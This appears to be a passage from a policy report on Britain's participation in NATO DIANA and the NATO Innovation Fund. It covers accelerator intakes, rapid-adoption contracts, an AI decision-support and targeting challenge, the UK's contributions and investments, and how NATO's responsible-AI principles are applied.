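Britain had 27 companies in the 2026 intake, or 18% of the total, the largest national group. Canada had 26, the United States 25, Germany nine and France seven. These figures do not include how many companies applied from each country, so they do not show whether British proposals were better or simply more numerous.

Few of the 27 British companies trained in London. The UK government's *The UK Accelerator welcomes eight companies into the 2026 NATO DIANA Programme* lists eight companies from seven countries, and only Slipstream Design is British. All eight work on contested electromagnetic environments, where an enemy jams or intercepts signals, so DIANA seems to have grouped companies by subject. A random eight from the whole intake would have included 1.4 British companies on average. One is about what chance would produce, so places at a site are evidently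 not reserved for companies from the host country.

The pattern was similar a year earlier. London took five of the 73 companies in the 2025 intake, including one British company, the imaging firm Metahelios, according to the UK government's *The UK Accelerator welcomes five innovators to 2025 cohort*. The announcement doesn't say how many of the 73 were British. Another of the five, AI Verse from France, works on the kind of images needed to train computer vision models such as vehicle classifiers.

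DIANA does not appear to have announced the 2027 intake yet. It announced the previous one on 10 December 2025, and the new companies are due to start in January.

At least one British company, JET Connectivity, reached the Mission Track in 2026, when NATO DIANA (2026) named it among the first five. It makes an AI-driven 5G network for places where normal communications have failed or are under attack, and it had trained at a site in Finland. British companies therefore benefit mainly from DIANA's Alliance-wide network, which they could use even if Britain had no site of its own. The London site mostly gives British officials and forces early contact with foreign companies.

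### From training to a military contract

DIANA's Rapid Adoption Service is meant to help armed forces adopt products from its programme. An Ally brings DIANA a need and the two write a specification together. They then set up an "opt-in programme", which lets DIANA award a research or prototype contract on the Ally's behalf. Other Allies can join later. If the prototype works, the Ally can buy the product without another competition.

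Britain has used the service at least twice. In December 2025, NATO DIANA (2025) described a contract for the MOD to test software from MyLanguage, a Californian company that had trained in Boston. The software translates speech between 23 languages offline, and the MOD is testing it for medical work in conflict and disaster zones. Mistranslating a patient's symptoms could do serious harm, so the trial needs to measure errors in each language, including in noisy and stressful conditions. DIANA can speed up the contract, but the MOD still needs evidence that satisfies JSP 936.

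The second British contract went to Microamp, a Polish company whose 5G equipment carries large amounts of data over narrow beams that are hard to detect or jam. The MOD's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command received the equipment six weeks after asking to opt in, according to NATO DIANA (2026). That is very quick for defence procurement, but it is only the time taken to start a trial. NATO's Rapid Adoption Action Plan sets a 24-month target for getting products into the armed forces, and Microamp's equipment has not yet reached that stage.

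The service can also help British companies sell abroad. In April 2026 it produced its first research contract for an Ally, when Canada's defence research agency hired HonuWorx, from Aberdeen, to study how the company's uncrewed underwater system could work at greater depths. HonuWorx had trained at a site in Nova Scotia (NATO DIANA, 2026). Working with end users and technical experts there probably helped.

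Skipping a second competition saves time, but an Ally may then buy a product without ever having compared it with rivals that did not apply to DIANA. DIANA's evaluators choose a company for its answer to a broad challenge, often before any armed force has written a detailed requirement. The trial therefore has to provide much of the evidence that a competition would have provided, and a ministry in a hurry may be tempted to treat a working demonstration as proof that the product is the best available.

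The evidence for DIANA's success is thin so far. The three announcements describe two trials and an engineering study, but give no contract values and report no bulk purchases. DIANA published them, along with the praise from JET Connectivity's chief executive, who credited DIANA's funding, mentoring and contacts for much of his company's progress. He may well be right, but DIANA picked companies that already looked promising, so they might have progressed without its help. A fair test would compare them with applicants that narrowly missed selection and count the military orders each group won over several years.

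### Decision Superiority, the challenge closest to AI

In April 2026 DIANA opened a separate competition, the Decision Superiority for NATO Warfighters challenge, for AI and related software to help NATO commanders plan and run operations. Companies had two weeks to apply. Their products had to be at least at TRL 7, the level at which a prototype has worked in realistic operating conditions.

The software is meant to work with platforms such as Maven Smart System NATO. Allied Command Operations, which plans and conducts NATO's military operations, already uses Maven to combine satellite images, radar data, logistics reports and other information into a shared, continuously updated picture. New software could add simulations, predict how an enemy might respond or let a commander ask the system questions in ordinary language.

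NATO DIANA's *DIANA's Decision Superiority for NATO Warfighters Challenge* describes a six-month process in which selected companies do not go to an accelerator site, so the London site has no part in it. In the first two months, companies work out possible uses with NATO commands and assess what accreditation their software would need. They then connect the software to a cloud environment that imitates the real platforms and demonstrate it to the commands. Each company receives €100,000, which has to cover the cost of the cloud provider. If a command or an Ally likes the result, DIANA can award a contract for a prototype, and possibly for full deployment, without further competition.

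In July, NATO DIANA (2026) announced ten winners. Biggs (2026), in *NATO DIANA selects ten innovators for its decision superiority challenge*, identifies one, Hadean, as British. It makes software that simulates large operations and generates alternative plans. Onebrief and Levato AS also make planning software, Watchtower Labs is building an AI system to support decisions, and Matrix Pro Sims makes training simulators. Flai turns laser scans into maps, Grist Mill Exchange runs a marketplace for commercial data, and Picogrid connects sensors and drones. The other two are Decent Cybersecurity and ETE Technology, a Turkish defence software company. Biggs doesn't mention choosing targets in any of the descriptions, although the challenge explicitly invited software for this.

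The full challenge statement, NATO DIANA's *Decision Superiority for NATO warfighters* (2026), calls for help with identifying and prioritising targets, assigning forces to them and deciding whether to engage. In its main example, an unidentified drone is near a civilian airport, and radar alone cannot show whether it is friendly. The platform combines the radar data with coarse video, calculates a high probability that the drone is an enemy attack drone, and requests authorisation to "neutralise the threat" in line with the rules of engagement.

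The statement does not name the six principles, but the example reflects some of them. A person has to authorise the attack, the rules of engagement apply, and analysts check the source and reliability of data before commanders decide. However, the statement does not call for companies to report false alarm rates, define the conditions in which their software works, reduce bias or give operators a way to switch it off. In the airport example, to judge whether a "high probability" was reliable, the commander would need to know how often the platform had mistaken a harmless drone for an attacker in tests.

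The software may still have to meet the principles. The competition's separate terms and conditions may add requirements, and NATO's own AI project teams are supposed to assess their work against all six. But companies respond to the criteria they are scored on. If traceability and error rates first come up after the demonstration, a company may have to rebuild a product that a command already wants, and the command will have a reason to accept one that falls short of the principles.

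The demonstrations are due by the end of December 2026. They will take place in a simulated setting, so they can show whether the software connects and produces useful plans, but much less about how it would cope with deception or missing data in a real crisis. NATO DIANA (2026) says that follow-on prototype contracts would allow longer use and validation, and those trials would be the natural time to test the software against the principles. If the MOD adopted one of the products for British forces, JSP 936 would also apply. If Allied Command Operations adopted it, British officers serving there could be relying on software that the MOD had never assessed.

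## Investing through the NATO Innovation Fund

DIANA's grants of €100,000 or €300,000 can help pay for a prototype, but they are too small to pay for a factory or years of further development. A company that needs millions usually sells shares to investors, and NATO set up the Innovation Fund to be one of them. It is a venture capital fund that buys stakes in young companies and relies on a few large successes to make up for the losses on those that fail. Britain is one of the countries that finance it.

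### Who pays and who decides

Allies launched the fund in June 2022 with €1 billion. By 2024 it had 24 member governments, and Canada became the 25th on 21 November 2026, according to the Canadian Department of National Defence's *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund* (2026). Dina's *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m* (2026) reported that Canada's contribution took total commitments past €1.1 billion.

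Seven Allies have not joined the fund: Albania, Croatia, France, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Slovenia and the United States. Their companies can join DIANA, but the fund invests directly only in companies based in participating countries, as The Logic reported when Canada was still hesitating to join. An American start-up could therefore train in London alongside a British one, but only the British company could sell shares to the fund.

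The fund is a limited partnership registered in Luxembourg, whose financial regulator supervises it. Its managers work from Amsterdam, with regional offices in London and Warsaw. As limited partners, the governments supply the money and share in any profit or loss, but they do not choose the investments, and neither does NATO. The NATO Innovation Fund's *The only fund built for the Alliance* describes the fund as a standalone firm with its own capital, governance and investment decisions.

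Limited partners have some say over who runs the fund. Under the *Letter of Commitment Concerning the NATO Innovation Fund* (2022), an interim committee with one representative from each participating Ally approved the independent directors and senior managers. The letter leaves the permanent committees' powers and voting rules to a separate partnership agreement, which the fund does not appear to have published, so outsiders cannot tell whether larger contributors get more votes. Britain could have objected to a proposed director in 2022, but it cannot order the fund to invest in a particular British company.

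### Selling shares instead of winning a grant

The fund makes initial investments of €3 million to €15 million and keeps money in reserve for later rounds. It gives priority to companies that have been through DIANA but does not guarantee them an investment.

Suppose the classifier company from the earlier example finishes DIANA's programme and needs €5 million. If the fund agrees that the company is worth €20 million before the investment and puts in the €5 million, the company is then worth €25 million and the fund owns a fifth. A sale for €100 million a few years later would bring the fund €20 million, provided the company had issued no more shares. If the company failed, the fund could lose all €5 million. Unlike DIANA, the fund would own part of the business, and it might also have a seat on the board.

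The fund also invests in other venture funds, which choose their own companies but must put at least 70% of their investments, by value, into participating countries. Investing this way gives it access to local knowledge and very small companies, but adds another layer between the governments and the technology. In July 2026 the NATO Innovation Fund (2026) announced that it was again backing Expeditions, a Warsaw firm whose second fund had raised €197 million from investors including Britain's BAE Systems.

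### What Britain pays

In March 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that taking part in the fund costs Britain about £11 million a year until the financial year 2029–30 (Parallel Parliament, *NATO Innovation Fund*, 2026). The government has apparently not published a total for Britain's contribution.

Britain will have paid £77 million into the fund by the end of 2029–30 if it began paying in 2023–24, the year the fund was established, and pays £11 million every year. At €1.15 to the pound, that is about €89 million, or 8% of the enlarged fund. Britain is probably one of the larger contributors, since the first 24 members would have paid about €42 million each if they had split €1 billion equally. The starting year is an assumption, so the real total could be higher or lower.

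The Ministry of Defence valued its holding in the fund at £22.3 million on 31 March 2026, up from £13.7 million a year earlier. The £8.6 million increase includes any new money Britain paid in during the year, so it cannot be read as profit. A holding worth less than the sum invested would be normal at this stage, because venture funds pay fees from the start and wait years to sell their stakes.

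These are small sums for the MOD. UKDI, Britain's own defence innovation body, has a protected budget of £400 million a year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence Equipment*, and the annual payment to the fund is less than 3% of that. The payment is closer in size to the £14.9 million committed in 2024–25 by the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, a British government fund for dual-use technology (Parallel Parliament's *National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2025)).

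Pollard gave the fund three objectives: to develop dual-use technology that Allies can adopt, to attract private investment and to make a profit. These can conflict, because a company may earn more by selling to car makers than to armies. The fund could then make money for the MOD without giving British forces anything new.

### The British investments

In June 2024, the NATO Innovation Fund announced its first round of investments, which included stakes in three British companies, Fractile, iCOMAT and Space Forge. It has since backed at least two more British ones and a venture fund that invests partly in Britain.

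| Investment | Date | Business | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractile | June 2024 | Computing hardware for large neural networks | Direct |
| iCOMAT | June 2024 | Light composite structures for aircraft and vehicles | None |
| Space Forge | June 2024 | Semiconductor materials made in orbit | Indirect at most |
| SatVu | February 2026 | Satellites that take thermal images | Its images could be input for AI |
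| Greenjets | July 2026 | Propulsion for uncrewed aircraft | Supports autonomous systems |
| Twin Track Ventures | After the first round | Venture fund for early start-ups | Possible, through its focus on computing and sensors |

The sizes of the fund's individual investments are mostly unknown. Science|Business reported that the fund had not disclosed the size of individual stakes in the first round. *The NATO Premium* (Turner, 2026) reports that SatVu raised a total of £30 million from all investors in a round that the fund led jointly with the British Business Bank and others.

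Fractile is the fund's clearest AI investment. The fund expects Fractile's technology to let the largest neural networks run faster and use less energy. This could help armed forces, which may have to run models on limited power, but any civilian data centre would want it too. The six principles apply only indirectly to Fractile's product, because a faster chip would speed up a targeting program whether or not the program followed them.

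Space Forge illustrates how early the fund invests. Its chief executive, Joshua Western, said in 2024 that the money would let the company develop the production version of its ForgeStar spacecraft. The fund was therefore investing well before an armed force could use the semiconductors the company hoped to make.

Twin Track Ventures is run by Nicola Sinclair, who used to lead the Royal Air Force's venture capital arm, and plans to invest £150,000 to £500,000 in each start-up, according to the NATO Innovation Fund. The fund's own minimum is €3 million, so Twin Track can reach British companies that are too young for a direct investment from the fund.

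### A billion euros in proportion

The €1 billion fund is intended to run for 15 years, which averages about €67 million a year. According to figures from the fund itself and the data company Dealroom, European start-ups in defence, security and resilience raised a record $8.7 billion in 2025. At $1.15 to the euro, the fund's yearly average is about 0.9% of that.

The average understates the fund's importance, because venture funds make most of their new investments early. If the fund invested the whole billion in five years, its share would be about 2.6%. It can also have more influence than its size suggests when its decision to invest persuades others to do the same. Even so, European defence start-ups do not depend on it, and many of those it backs could probably have raised the money elsewhere.

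Governments have turned to private finance for larger amounts. At NATO's Ankara summit in July 2026, Allies called on financial institutions to lend more to defence, security and resilience companies and buy more of their shares. Barclays and NatWest were among those that welcomed the call, and the group had already mobilised $217 billion, according to the NATO Innovation Fund's *A Call to Action, Answered* (2026). That is nearly 190 times the size of the fund, though the two figures are not strictly comparable, because banks mostly lend and a start-up with no sales can rarely repay a loan. The call does not commit any bank to a particular sum.

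### Departures, pace and results

Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, reported that four of the fund's founding partners have left and that one of them is taking legal action over pay. It also reported that Klaus Hommels, then the chair, moved to a new role in September 2025 after questions about possible conflicts of interest. Turnover on this scale is a weakness in a fund that promises companies support for up to 15 years, because founders rely on particular partners for advice and for backing in later rounds.

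The fund has presented the changes as an improvement. When Kelly Chen, a founding partner, left in July 2025 to start a new venture, the NATO Innovation Fund (2025) thanked her and said two experienced new partners would help it move "even more rapidly and decisively". That September, the NATO Innovation Fund (2025) described Fiona Murray's promotion from vice-chair to chair as one of the "expanded roles" board members were taking on. These statements address doubts about the fund's capacity but do little to settle the questions about conflicts of interest, though Murray has since discussed the controversies on Sifted's podcast.

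It is harder to judge whether the fund has invested too slowly. The NATO Innovation Fund's *Statement on principal adverse impacts of investment decisions on sustainability factors* (2026) reports that 18 companies and nine venture funds sent it sustainability data for 2025. At €3 million to €15 million each, first investments in 18 companies would total €54 million to €270 million, or 5% to 27% of the original €1 billion after about two and a half years. This excludes any later rounds or stakes in other funds. Investing 5% in that time would be slow and 27% would be reasonable, but the fund has not published enough detail to narrow the range.

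Military results are just beginning to appear. Uplift360, a materials company in the portfolio, won a multi-year agreement from Luxembourg's defence directorate in July 2026. This is better evidence that the fund speeds up adoption than another funding round would be, because a defence ministry has committed to being a customer, but one agreement is not enough to prove it. Judging profits fairly will take longer. The fund puts development cycles at seven to ten years, and a 15-year life from its establishment in 2023 would end in 2038.

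Allies discussed the fund in the North Atlantic Council on 4 November 2026, at a meeting on how to strengthen innovation in defence and security (NATO, 2026). Murray and the fund's president, Ari Jónsson, briefed the meeting, and the heads of the rocket company Isar Aerospace and of Expeditions spoke for the private sector. The Brussels Times' *NATO’s €1 billion venture fund seeks cutting-edge tech for defence dominance* (2026) quoted NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, praising the fund for connecting Allied ambition with talent and capital, but reported no decision on more money or a successor. The existing pool is legally "Sub-Fund 1", so Allies could probably add a second without a new structure. Britain would then have to decide whether to keep paying after 2029–30, years before it knew how the first sub-fund had performed.

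### Whether the fund has to apply the six principles

In the 2024 revision, Allies hoped that the fund would encourage responsible design. The firmest public commitment to do so is the fund's own *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026). Before investing, the fund assesses a company's business plan and technology against NATO's six principles, along with its leadership and the harm its product might cause. It then reviews responsible use every year. On paper, this goes further than DIANA, whose published selection criteria omit the six principles.

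An assessor could therefore ask the classifier company how its program performs in snow and who would be responsible for its mistakes. But the policy sets no minimum standard and does not specify what test results a company must supply. Meeting some of the principles also depends on the eventual user. For example, a start-up that builds an off switch does not control how much time a commander will have to use it.

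According to the NATO Innovation Fund's *Article 8 SFDR website sustainability-related disclosures* (2026), when a deal looks doubtful, the head of sustainability consults the investment committee, the top lawyer and the head of compliance. If a breach seems unavoidable, the audit and risk committees join the discussion and look for the course that best serves the fund's interests. The procedure neither requires the fund to drop the deal nor gives Britain and the other limited partners a vote on it.

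The fund excludes companies whose main business is making weapons that international law prohibits. It counts nuclear weapons among them, so it will not back a specialist maker of warheads for Britain's deterrent, even though the MOD helps to finance the fund. Its position on autonomous weapons is close to Britain's. It has no such rule against them, but follows the guiding principles of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons.

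These rules are newer than the first investments. The NATO Innovation Fund's *Sustainability related disclosures required for Article 8 funds* (2024), published a month before the first round, listed exclusions for fracking, tar sands, coal, alcohol, gambling and pornography, but the list did not mention prohibited weapons or NATO's principles. The fund may already have been checking for both internally. But it can remove the rules from its policy unless the unpublished partnership agreement contains a stronger duty.

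Outsiders can do little to check how the policy works in practice. The summary of the 2026 disclosures mentions "artificial intelligence indicators", but the detailed list of measures contains none. The statement for 2025 covers emissions, pay gaps and the share of women on boards, but has no measure of compliance with the six principles. Stakes in other funds are even harder to check, since only one of the nine funds supplied enough data on its companies to fill in even some of the indicators. If Twin Track put £150,000 into a British targeting start-up, the MOD would be helping to finance the company through two layers of managers, and the public could not tell whether either layer had tested it against the principles Britain endorsed.
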